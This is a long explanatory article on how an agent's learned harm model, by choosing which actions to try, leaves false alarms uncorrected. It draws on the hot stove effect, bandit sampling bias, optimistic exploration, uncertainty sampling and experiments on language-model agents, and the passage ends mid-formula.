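# Can an agent trust its own learned harm model when that model steers its exploration?

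## How a harm model comes to choose its own data

A harm model is the learned part of an agent that estimates how likely or severe harm would be if the agent took a given action or entered a given state. The agent may be a program, a robot, or a medical trial that picks each patient's dose by a rule. Such agents often consult the harm model before acting, then use the outcomes to improve it. The current estimates therefore determine which outcomes the agent can learn from, and a mistake in them can prevent the agent from gathering the evidence that would have revealed it.

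A spam filter's decisions affect which of its mistakes get reported, as *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) points out. If the filter passes a spam message, the user sees it in the inbox and can report it. Messages marked as spam go to a folder the user seldom opens. Suppose the filter wrongly marks a plumber's invoices as spam. Each new invoice goes to the folder and nobody reports the mistake, so even after a hundred invoices the filter has learned nothing about plumbers. If it had made the opposite mistake and passed a fraudster's messages, a few reports from the inbox would have corrected it.

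### The loop in four steps

1. The harm model estimates the harm of each available action.
2. The agent chooses an action from those estimates, typically by ruling out everything above some limit.
3. The agent observes the outcome of the action it took, and of no other.
4. The harm model updates on that outcome, and the next round starts from the new estimates.

The third step makes the feedback one-sided, because the agent never sees the outcomes of actions it avoided or blocked. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) gave an early formal account, in which a learner accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only on the items it accepts. Similarly, banks find out whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. Courts that set bail also get one-sided feedback. A defendant in pretrial detention cannot fail to appear for trial, as *Bridging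 Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, so the court cannot find out whether a forecast that this person would have absconded was right.

Retraining on new data creates the loop only if the model's decisions affect which observations reach the training set. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe the decision as a gate that an observation must pass through to reach the training set, with hiring, lending and police patrols as examples. A weather model can retrain every night on whether it rained without creating the loop, because its forecasts do not affect what the rain gauge records.

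The four-step loop, in which some outcomes are never observed, is easy to confuse with one in which the decision changes the outcome itself. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor prognosis, so they go untreated and die sooner, as predicted, although their tumours respond best to radiation. The hospital sees every outcome, and the model appears to distinguish long survivors from short ones as well as ever. A real system can have both problems. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lenders whose applicants change in response to the lending model, while the lenders learn about repayment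 only from the applicants they accept.

An agent can reopen the gate by exploring, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn about them. The spam filter could deliver one in every hundred suspect messages to the inbox and see whether the user complains. Exploration is also how an agent finds better ways to do its work. But *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that breaks safety constraints while trying something new may cause harm, and its operators may then take it offline, which also ends its learning. So designers often use the harm model to determine where the agent may explore. The region open to the agent and the quality of its model then depend on each other. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes how a wider region yields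 more data and a more accurate model, which in turn allows a wider region. This dependence can also keep an agent in a small region, because everything outside that region stays unknown unless the model can extrapolate beyond it.

### Which errors the loop corrects

A false alarm is a harm estimate that is too high, so a safe action looks harmful, as with the plumber's invoices. A missed harm is an estimate that is too low, so a harmful action looks safe, as with the fraudster's messages in the inbox.

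An invented delivery robot can cross a town by five routes, and harm means a fall. The robot uses any route whose estimated chance of a fall is at most 10%. At the end of the month, it replaces the estimate for each route it used with the frequency of falls it observed there. To keep luck out of the example, the numbers of falls given below match the true chances exactly.

| Route | True chance of a fall | Estimate at the start | Crossings in the month | Falls | Estimate at the end |
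|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paved path | 2% | 2% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Gravel lane | 5% | 8% | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Cobbled alley | 20% | 5% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Wooden bridge | 1% | 30% | 0 | none to observe | 30% |
| Steep steps | 40% | 40% | 0 | none to observe | 40% |

The cobbled alley was a missed harm, which the robot discovered by falling twenty times. It has avoided the alley since the second month. The wooden bridge was a false alarm, perhaps because the designers thought it looked rickety. It is the safest crossing in town, but the robot avoids it and so will never learn this. A false alarm goes uncorrected only if it is large enough to change the robot's behaviour. The estimate for the gravel lane also started slightly too high, but at 8% it was under the limit, so the robot kept using the lane and the error disappeared.

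An agent that avoids predicted harm discovers the harms it missed by suffering them, but leaves its false alarms untested. Luck alone can produce this asymmetry. On a route with a 5% risk of a fall, one first crossing in twenty ends in a fall. A robot that relies on raw frequencies then estimates the risk at 100% and never returns. If the first crossing goes well, the robot estimates the risk at 0% and keeps crossing until its estimate rises towards 5%. Overestimates caused by bad luck therefore persist while more crossings correct the underestimates, to a degree that depends on the learning rule.

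Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, warn of the same trap in lending. Practitioners commonly blame one-sided feedback for an imbalance in the data, since approved borrowers repay more often than applicants at large would. The worse danger, in their argument, is that the lender collects too few cases exactly where the model wrongly predicts failure, so that it may never correct itself even with a steady supply of new feedback. (They call these errors false negatives, because a "positive" prediction in their setting is a favourable one.)

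An agent can't rely on experience to correct the harms its model misses, because correction comes only after harm, which is too late if the first instance is fatal. Correction is also slow when harm is rare. If a route topples the robot once in a thousand crossings on average, there is about an 82% chance of seeing no falls in 200 crossings. And an agent that looks for low risk estimates will tend to find missed harms. Prinster and colleagues describe this effect for an agent that estimates the risk of many candidate policies (rules for picking actions) and deploys the most ambitious one that still looks safe. The selection favours estimates that understate the risk. If ten routes are equally dangerous and the estimates scatter around the truth, the route that looks safest is probably the one whose risk is most underestimated.

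### Why a good calibration score can mislead

Engineers often check a harm model by its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If the robot's model assigns a 5% chance of a fall to many crossings, about 5% of those crossings should end in one. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines perfect calibration as

E[y | p(x) = v] = v, for every value v that the model outputs,

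where x is the situation, p(x) the model's probability and y the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average in this formula runs over a particular distribution of situations. Change the distribution and the same model may fail.

In the second month the robot uses only the paved path and the gravel lane. The model predicts falls in 2% and 5% of crossings, and the robot falls at exactly those rates, so the calibration score is perfect. The score is valid for those two routes, but it doesn't cover the three that the robot avoids, where the estimates miss by almost ten percentage points on average, entirely because of the bridge. More months of perfect scores would add no information about the bridge, and they might even do damage if they led the operators to trust the model when it rules out a route.

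Lu (2026) makes the general point in *One Probability, Two Roles* that once forecasts influence what happens next, calibration is a property of the joint system that produces both forecasts and outcomes, and a claim about calibration typically needs enough visits to the situations it covers. Anyone who reports that the robot's model is calibrated should therefore state the route-choosing rule and the routes for which this holds.

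Averages can also hide errors in places the robot has visited. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) distinguishes calibration on average, where the mean prediction equals the overall event rate, from calibration across the whole range of predictions. A model that is calibrated on average can still be wrong within subgroups. Suppose the gravel lane is wet for half of the robot's crossings, and the chance of a fall is 9% when it is wet and 1% when it is dry. An estimate of 5% matches the average but is too low for wet crossings and too high for dry ones. The robot has the data to discover this error, but it has no data for the bridge.

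### Ignorance, chance and the wrong kind of model

A model might do better if it also estimated its own uncertainty. To do that, it has to separate two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible randomness in the process itself. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses the example of a gambler who must pick one of several roulette wheels without knowing how each of them works. Watching the wheels for an evening would teach the gambler which one favours red, but not where the ball will land next.

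However, more data helps only if it comes from the right place. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two locations and a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every observation at the first location is a fresh coin flip, unrelated to the bit, while a single observation at the second reveals the bit. A learner that samples only the first location can collect a million observations and still be at even odds about the bit. Young distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that can be removed only by collecting data elsewhere. The robot's uncertainty about the bridge is of the second kind, and a harm model that chooses its own data can easily produce it.

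Misspecification is a different failure, in which the truth lies outside the set of possibilities that the model can represent or that it assumes. For example, a model of the gravel lane with no input for rain will treat the difference between wet and dry days as pure chance, no matter how many crossings it learns from. Researchers disagree about how to label such cases. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, one school counts any uncertainty that remains within the chosen class of models as irreducible, while another objects that a richer class would remove some of it. For safety, the label matters less than the fact that a misspecified model can report very little epistemic uncertainty and still be wrong.

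Valdrighi and colleagues give a small example in which misspecification and one-sided feedback work together. Every loan applicant would repay, and nine in ten are of type −1 while the rest are of type +1. The lender's model has one adjustable number θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)) for an applicant of type x. The two types' probabilities must add up to one, so the model cannot represent the fact that both always repay. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best fit would be θ = 0, which gives both types a 50% chance of repayment, enough for a loan under the lender's threshold. But a lender that starts with any θ above 0 accepts only type +1. All of these borrowers repay, so the best fit to their records is the largest θ allowed. With B = 5, the model gives the accepted type a 99.3% chance of repayment and the rejected type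 0.7%. This is a false alarm for nine-tenths of applicants, but the lender's records cover only the other tenth, for whom the predictions are almost exactly right.

### Avoid, seek or ask

An agent with a usable measure of its own uncertainty can respond to it in three ways, each of which affects the loop differently.

The agent can avoid uncertain options by adding a safety margin to each harm estimate, with a larger margin where it has less data. The robot would then stay off a route with an estimated risk of 4% if it had crossed that route only twice. This guards against missed harms but causes more false alarms, which persist because the robot collects no new data on the routes it avoids.

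The agent can seek out uncertainty. The robot would cross the bridge because it has never done so, and one month of crossings would replace its 30% estimate with something near 1%. It would also go down the steep steps if its estimate there were equally uncertain. Seeking out uncertainty corrects both overestimates and underestimates of harm, but the agent suffers falls in getting the information.

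The agent can also ask for help from a person who knows the bridge, or from an operator who steers the robot across. This provides evidence that the agent's own choices would have kept it from collecting, but it takes the helper's time and is limited by what the helper knows. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the driving agent requests advice when either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty is high, and trains on the expert's actions along with its own.

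How an agent should respond to uncertainty depends on more than how uncertain it is. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, argues that a slightly uncertain action may be worth attempting if the agent can undo it, but that the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if the action is irreversible. The agent should also consider how much time and effort another observation would take and how likely it is to resolve the uncertainty. Asking for help whenever its confidence drops would leave the agent with little autonomy.

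Many designs mix the responses. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a walking robot heads for states where its model is uncertain and avoids states from which the model confidently predicts it could not recover. The robot can still explore a state that looks dangerous on thin evidence, so it can discover some false alarms. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), the agent plans optimistically inside a learned simulation, but in the real world it hands control to a cautious older policy when a pessimistic forecast of harm exceeds its budget. By contrast, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, argue that optimism makes an agent vulnerable to traps and misspecification, so their agent leaves exploration to a mentor, an outside source that can act in its place.

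The use of uncertainty therefore varies by field. A simple learner avoids whatever once hurt it and ignores uncertainty. Active learning favours uncertain options, safe Bayesian optimisation does so only among actions already safe enough to try according to its model, and agents that face irreversible harm mostly avoid uncertain options or ask for help.

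## A learner that avoids whatever once hurt it

The delivery robot choosing among five routes faces a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown results and sees only the results of the options it chooses. Most research on bandits is about rewards. Harm is a reward with the sign reversed, so an average that is too low when measured as reward is too high when measured as harm.

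### The hot stove effect

In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March gave the name "hot stove effect" to the asymmetry that keeps a robot off a route after one unlucky fall. The name refers to a cat that once jumped on a hot stove and afterwards would not jump even on a cold one. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, describes the result as a bias against the riskier of two options when people choose from experience. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, gives the example of people who revisit only the restaurants they liked.

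The effect is easy to calculate in a small case. Suppose an option causes harm with probability 0.2, and a learner tries it once. If that trial causes harm, the learner never tries the option again. Otherwise, it tries once more. Its estimate of the probability of harm is the share of its trials that ended in harm.

| First trial | Second trial | Share of learners | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
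| Harm | none | 20% | 100% |
| Harmless | Harm | 16% | 50% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 64% | 0% |

Learners whose first trial was harmless end with an average estimate of 0.1. The average over all learners is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, although the true chance is 0.2.

Pooled across learners, the observations give the correct harm rate. Out of 100 such learners, 20 stop after a harmful first trial, and 16 of the remaining 80 are harmed on the second. That makes 36 harms in 180 trials, or exactly 20%. The bias appears when each learner forms its own estimate and those estimates are averaged, because a learner with one bad trial counts as much as a learner with two trials. A fleet of robots that pooled its records would avoid this error.

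The average also doesn't show how the estimates are spread. Almost two-thirds of these learners think the option is perfectly safe. When harm is rare, a few learners that experienced it can raise the average estimate of harm even though most of the others never encountered it, so a pessimistic average doesn't protect the typical learner.

### Learners that only cut back

The bias remains even when avoidance is incomplete. If the learner also returns with probability 0.1 after a harmful first trial, its average estimate after such a trial falls from 1 to 0.96, and the overall average falls only from 0.28 to 0.272.

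Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves a general version. In one of his examples, a firm prefers graduates of university A but hires a few from university B when too many of its first choices decline, so it still learns about B, but more slowly. In his simplest model, payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is above zero or one more if it is not. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero.

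This happens because a bad first impression keeps more weight in the final average than a good one. If the first two payoffs average +1, they make up two of the final twelve observations, and the expected final average is 1/6. If they average −1, they make up two of only three, and the expected final average is −2/3. Denrell proves that the average comes out too low for any payoff distribution with a finite mean, as long as a better first impression leads to a larger second sample. The same holds for a learner that gives recent results more weight. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more, and it fades as samples accumulate.

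A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, which describes how good such options tend to be, and revises this belief less when the sample is small, which should help. Denrell shows that if the prior is accurate, the average belief of many Bayesian learners is right, but most of them still end up on the pessimistic side. With the same rule of ten more samples or one more, 53.4% of the learners hold a belief below the prior average when the variance of the noise in a single payoff equals the variance between options. When the noise variance is five times as large, 57.7% do. Only half of the options are actually below that average.

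None of these learners has made a mistake. Those that started badly took few further samples, so they hold mildly negative beliefs with little confidence. Those that started well sampled a lot more. Some of them found that they had been lucky, and their beliefs fell below the average too. The rest can hold strongly positive beliefs, because a lot of data supports them. Many small negative beliefs balance fewer large positive ones. A learner that raised its estimate because most similar learners are too pessimistic would make the estimate worse, since it is already the best one given what the learner has seen. The pessimism lies in the pattern of beliefs across learners, and only more data can change it.

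### Correcting the average by weighting

An analyst can remove the bias of the learner that returns with probability 0.1 after harm by dividing each second observation by the probability that the learner would make it, and counting zero where the learner made none. Second trials after a harmless start keep a weight of 1, because they were certain to happen. Those after a harmful start get a weight of 10, because each also represents nine others that never took place. The weighted second observation then averages exactly 0.2. This is the simplest case of importance weighting, which is also used to correct the training data of classifiers and to compare policies.

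Weighting the second trial increases its variance. An ordinary observation of this option has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while the weighted one has a variance of 0.52, because about one learner in 250 is harmed, returns and is harmed again, and that second harm counts as ten. Averaging it with the first harm gives such a learner an estimated probability of 5.5, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Over all learners, the average of the first trial and the weighted second has a variance of 0.17, slightly worse than the 0.16 from the first trial alone.

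A single learner is therefore better off with the plain average, whose mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) is about 0.159. But averaging across learners reduces variance and not bias, so the weighted estimate is more accurate once an analyst combines the records of four or more learners. Weighting also requires that the learner's chance of returning is known and above zero, so it can't be used for the original learner, which never returns after harm.

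### What the theorems say about bandit data

The small example is typical of data that learning algorithms collect. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) studies adaptively collected data, in which earlier results influence which observations come later. Its theorem has two conditions, stated here in terms of reward.

- **Exploit.** If the algorithm would pick an option given a certain record, it would also pick it given an equally long record with a higher average, all else being equal.
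- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the algorithm does not pick an option, that option's past results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

Under these conditions, after any fixed number of rounds, the expected average of every option is at or below its true mean. The two are equal only if the number of times the algorithm tries the option does not depend on that option's results. With two options, the first condition is enough.

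The proof compares lucky and unlucky records for one option partway through, with the results of all other options held fixed, as the second condition permits. If the option's results have been high by luck, the algorithm tries it more often, and the new results pull its average down towards the true value. If they have been low by luck, the algorithm tries it less often, and its average stays low. This is the hot stove effect, but here it applies to the best option as well as the worst, and to algorithms that explore deliberately.

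Nie and colleagues also work out exact results for a learner that tries two options once each, then gives the third trial to the one that did better, with ties going to the first option. If both options are harmless with probability 0.8, their formulas give an average estimated harm of 26.4% for the first option and 21.6% for the second, against a true 20% for both. Because the options are identical, the gap comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule.

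Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, object that this result can mislead practitioners. It concerns an option fixed in advance and an experiment of fixed length, whereas people usually stop when the results look convincing and then report the winner. Shin and colleagues derive a formula that also covers experiments with a flexible end:

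bias = −Cov(average, number of trials) / E[number of trials].

In the first worked example, learners with lower estimates of harm have made more trials, so the covariance is negative, at −0.144. Dividing it by the expected 1.8 trials and reversing the sign gives 0.08, the gap between 0.28 and 0.2.

Shin and colleagues separate three sources of bias. Sampling an option more often when it does well biases its average reward down. Stopping the experiment once the results look good biases the average up, and so does choosing the best-looking option afterwards. These effects can partly cancel, or one can outweigh the others. Shin and colleagues prove that under lil' UCB, a widely studied algorithm, the average reward of the option reported as best is biased up.

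An agent tends to overestimate the harm of a fixed option that it avoids after bad results, and it can underestimate the harm of the option it singles out as safest. The second error can be large. If each of the ten equally dangerous routes causes a fall with probability 0.2 and the robot tries each one ten times, the route with the fewest falls will on average show a fall rate of about 3%. An operator who relied on that route's record would expect about one-sixth as many falls as actually follow.

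Stopping has a similar effect in reverse if bad results end the trials. For example, a learner may keep using an option until its first harm and then quit for good. If the true chance of harm is p, the formula that Shin and colleagues give for an experiment that ends at its first success implies that the learner's estimate at quitting averages p ln(1/p)/(1 − p). This is too high, and by a larger factor when harm is rarer. The average is 0.40 for p = 0.2, twice the true chance, and about 0.047 for p = 0.01, almost five times the true chance.

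The direction of the bias can also depend on the outcome. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider a company that tests prototypes of an online service and accepts each one as soon as its average revenue crosses an upper limit. The measured averages are too high across all outcomes, but too low among the prototypes that the company discards. A safety team that accepts options as soon as their records look good enough has the same problem. If the team knew only that such testing makes options look too safe overall, it might raise its harm estimate for a rejected option, even though that estimate is already too high.

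### How large the bias is

The theorems above give the direction of the bias, but its size depends on how much the algorithm explores. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate that size for UCB1, a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less often, and for related algorithms. They compare the bias with the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average.

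For an option that is clearly worse than the best, the bias is small compared with the standard error, and the bigger problem is that the algorithm has rarely tried the option. For a single best option, the bias is smaller still. But when several options tie for best, the algorithm keeps switching between them in response to small runs of luck, which makes the bias close to the standard error in size. Under UCB1, the ratio of bias to standard error then shrinks only as 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds.

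This matters for any confidence bound on harm, meaning a limit that the true value stays within with a stated probability if the bound's assumptions hold. Wang and colleagues run a one-sided test on three tied options over 1,000 rounds. It wrongly declares an option worse than claimed 6.8% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, and the excess is barely smaller with 10,000 rounds. Applied to harm, this test flags an option as more dangerous than a limit, so it raises too many false alarms. The opposite test, which certifies an option as safer than the limit, errs less often than intended. Ordinary two-sided intervals have close to their stated coverage because the two errors cancel.

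Here, an upper bound on harm therefore errs on the cautious side for an option named in advance. The result does not cover an option that the agent picked because its record looked safest.

Wang and colleagues correct the one-sided tests by shifting the threshold by an amount that depends on the algorithm, the variability of the results and the number of tied options. This correction is useful because UCB1 picks options deterministically. The chance of picking a given option at any moment is 0 or 1, so results can't be weighted by the inverse of that chance, as they can with algorithms that choose at random and give every option a positive chance.

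### Optimism and what it costs

An agent can also counter avoidance while it is still collecting data. Under a principle called optimism under uncertainty, it treats each option as being about as harmless as the data still allow. UCB1 follows this principle by adding a bonus to each average reward. Translated into harm, it subtracts the bonus and picks the option with the lowest score:

estimated harm − √(2 ln t / n),

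where t is the current round and n is the number of times the agent has tried the option. By round 10, let a robot have crossed a bridge once, with a fall, and used a path eight times, with two falls. The bridge scores 1 − 2.15 = −1.15 and the path 0.25 − 0.76 = −0.51. (Only the order of the scores matters.) So the robot goes back to the bridge, although its only crossing ended in a fall.

An optimistic learner can correct its estimates because it keeps testing them. If the bridge is dangerous, the robot falls again, the estimate stays high and the bonus shrinks. If the first fall was bad luck, later crossings bring the estimate down. The learner eventually retries even an option it hasn't tried for a long time, because t keeps growing while that option's n stays the same.

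A pessimistic agent adds the bonus as a safety margin instead of subtracting it. The bridge then scores 3.15 and the path 1.01, so the robot avoids the bridge, n stays at 1, and the margin grows every round. An agent that ignores uncertainty can also get stuck. Wang and colleagues note that a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far, can permanently abandon the best option. In simulations with three options, Nie and colleagues found that the bias in the best option's average soon vanished under lil' UCB but levelled off under the greedy rule, because the greedy rule can stop trying that option.

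The optimistic agent causes real harm while gathering information. Suppose one option causes harm with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.6. Wang and colleagues use an approximation in which UCB1 keeps the scores of all options nearly equal. Under this approximation, UCB1 chooses the more dangerous option about 51 times in 1,000 rounds. Those choices cause about 31 harms, whereas the safer option would have caused about 10 in those rounds. By 10,000 rounds, the number of dangerous choices has risen to about 94, and it never stops growing.

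More exploration lowers the bias but steeply raises the total loss from choosing worse options. Wang and colleagues show that, within the UCB family, the ratio of bias to standard error falls as one over the square root of that loss, so halving this ratio takes about four times the loss. That may be acceptable if a fall only scratches the robot, but the argument for optimism assumes that the agent can survive being wrong and try again.

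### How language-model agents react to losses

A language-model agent usually learns from its gains and losses without any change to the model's weights, by reading a record of its past choices before it chooses again. This does not guarantee that the agent will behave like either an optimistic or a pessimistic bandit algorithm, and experiments have found several different patterns.

A learner can react to harm strongly but briefly. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that paid 1 nine times in ten and lost 10 otherwise. The gamble loses money on average, but the models took it in 74% to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and how it received its history. Humans took it in 71%. Right after losing 10, the models mostly avoided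 the gamble, but they returned to it one round later. The loss did not teach them lasting avoidance, so they kept taking a gamble with a rare, large loss. However, the experiment showed participants what both options would have paid, so they could still learn about the gamble while avoiding it.

A learner's choices can depend more on how often losses occur than on how large they are. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks with different mixes of gains and occasional penalties. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that the frequency of penalties affected the models' choices more than people's. Most of the models, though not GPT, also gave losses more weight relative to gains than people did. A learner guided by the frequency of penalties could come to prefer an option whose harm is rare but severe.

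In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a foraging game with one-sided feedback. The agent chose among nine locations. Rewards rose from one location to the next, and so did the risk of a predator attack, which the agent had to learn from experience. In the second half of 120 solo rounds, the model chose safer locations than people did (4.3 on average, against 4.9), and predators attacked it in 24% of rounds, against 33% for people. It earned about the same. Okada and colleagues also fitted a learning rate, the share of the gap between expected and actual results that the learner closes each time. It was 0.71 for the model and 0.53 for people, so a single attack changed the model's estimates more.

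That pattern is consistent with a hot stove effect, but the experiment does not establish that avoidance kept false alarms from being corrected. In the fitted model, Llama is also somewhat more averse to risk, which would make it cautious even if its estimates were accurate. A few sentences in the prompt had a much larger effect. Agents told that they were averse to risk chose location 3.1 on average and earned 7.7 points a round, while agents told that they liked risk chose 7.2 and earned 14.7, with attacks in 58% of rounds.

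Other models hardly respond to disappointing results. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose 100 times between two planets where they might find gold. When both planets yielded gold a quarter of the time, the models almost always started with the one named first. At the least random sampling setting, they then made at least 80% of their choices for a single planet in at least 90% of runs. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched only 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 9%. The fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22, compared with 0.71 for Llama. One bad result would not drive these agents away from an option, but they hardly ever gather evidence about the option they ignore, so a false alarm about it would persist just the same. More random output did not reliably help. When one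 planet was better, Gemini at the most random setting switched after half of its failures, and its winnings fell by about a third.

In small models, a failure can even make the same action more likely. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports tests of six small models that called software tools. Once the failed call and its error message were in the transcript, every model became more likely to write that exact call again. In 19% of cases, the model's most probable output repeated the call word for word, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy a call that was already in the text, whatever its result.

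More capable agents can make the opposite mistake and draw too broad a lesson. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on new text games with hidden rules. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one agent built on Claude Opus 5 tried a combination that failed. The method that rewrote its instructions between games then added a rule against many other combinations the agent had not tried, including one that would have worked. Another Opus 5 agent concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept repeating the recipes it knew.

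This is the hot stove effect with generalisation added. Just as the cat avoids stoves, an agent with a written rule can avoid a whole class of actions because of one bad result, and so get no chance to correct the rule. Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the events behind it, so that the agent can recheck how thin the evidence was. With Kimi K3, keeping the complete history instead of such summaries gave the largest improvement from early to late games among the memory methods compared, though with Opus 5 two methods that extract lessons did slightly better. The agents also varied what they tried less than people did. After a worse game, the top three human players set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

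Longer reasoning seems to improve an agent's conclusions more than its choice of evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in a game with four buttons. One button lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with no reward or penalty along the way, and then had to name the odd one out. The study measured how much success each player lost by pressing uninformative buttons and how much by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. Extended reasoning cut the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from uninformative presses by only 3.0. Several models then drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press.

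## Active learning that asks only where the model expects to learn

A bandit learner finds out what an option does by trying it. In active learning, a model instead picks which of many unlabeled examples a person or an experiment should label. For instance, a robot could send an engineer photographs of slopes and ask which would topple it. A badly chosen question wastes the engineer's time but does not make the robot fall. The model still chooses its own data, so it can fail to pick the examples that would correct its mistakes.

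Active learning is attractive because it can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose every slope above some unknown angle topples the robot and every slope below it is safe. An active learner can sort the slopes by steepness, ask about the middle one, discard the half whose labels it can now infer, and repeat. Dasgupta calculates in *Two faces of active learning* that this search needs about 20 labels where ordinary learning from random examples needs a million.

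### Uncertainty sampling

The simplest general method is uncertainty sampling.

1. The learner gets labels for a few examples picked at random.
2. It fits a classifier to all the labels it has.
3. It finds the unlabelled example about which the classifier is least certain. This is usually the one closest to the boundary between two answers. If the model outputs a probability of harm, it is the example closest to 50%.
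4. It gets that label and returns to step 2.

This procedure works much like the search above if a single angle separates safe slopes from dangerous ones, but it can fail badly if none does.

### The group that never gets a label

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example with one input and four groups of data. The version below keeps the original group sizes and error rates but uses slopes of increasing steepness as the groups. The classifier can only set one steepness threshold, labelling slopes below it "safe" and slopes above it "topples".

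| Slopes | Share | Truth | Learner's final line | Best possible line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 45% | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gravel, slightly steeper | 5% | Topples | Safe | Topples |
| Medium | 5% | Lower half safe, upper half topples | Right about both halves | Topples |
| Steep | 45% | Topples | Topples | Topples |
| **Error rate** | | | **5%** | **2.5%** |

If the learner starts with ten random labels, there is a 35% chance that all of them come from the gentle and steep slopes. In that case, its first line falls between those two groups, among the medium slopes. The learner queries the slope closest to the line, which is a medium one. The new label moves the line a little, but the line stays among the medium slopes, so the next query is also a medium slope. As long as there are new medium slopes to query, the learner never queries anything else. It ends up with a line that splits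 the medium slopes perfectly but misclassifies all the gravel. The best line would make half as many errors, but the learner won't find it however many more labels it gets.

The model's error on the gravel slopes is a missed harm. If "safe" and "topples" were swapped throughout the table, the same line would produce a false alarm, and the learner would be just as unlikely to discover it. Uncertainty sampling can leave any error uncorrected if the model is confident in it, whereas an agent that avoids predicted harm mainly leaves false alarms uncorrected. The robot could still discover the missed harm by driving onto the gravel, but the engineer's labels were supposed to make that unnecessary.

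This happens partly because the model is misspecified, since no single line fits all four groups. The learner also computes its confidence from one line, although its first labels fit any line between the gentle and the steep slopes. Dasgupta points out that a learner that kept all of these lines as candidates would ask about the gravel, because the lines disagree there. An early method of this kind asks about an example only if the remaining candidates disagree, and drops every candidate that the answer contradicts. That would be too strict for the robot, because one safe medium slope would eliminate the best line. Later methods drop a candidate only when its error rate is clearly higher than the best candidate's.

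Dasgupta and Hsu propose a different remedy. Their learner groups the unlabelled examples by similarity, then asks for the labels of random members of each cluster. It asks more often in clusters with mixed labels and splits them into smaller ones. Because it samples randomly within each cluster, its estimate of each cluster's mix is valid. But it can still choose its questions badly. For example, two clusters might each hold half of the data, with the less common label making up 5% of one and 50% of the other. The learner asks ten times as often about the evenly mixed cluster. If the mix there is pure chance, those questions achieve nothing. The learner would then do better to sample at random from all the data, because a few more questions about the other cluster might let it split that cluster into two pure parts.

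### Importance-weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, let the learner concentrate its questions but keep a record of how strongly it did so. For each new example, the learner computes a probability p of asking for the label, then flips a coin with that probability. If it asks, it stores the label with weight 1/p. It then picks the candidate model h with the lowest weighted loss,

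L(h) = (1/T) Σ (Q/p) × loss of h on the example,

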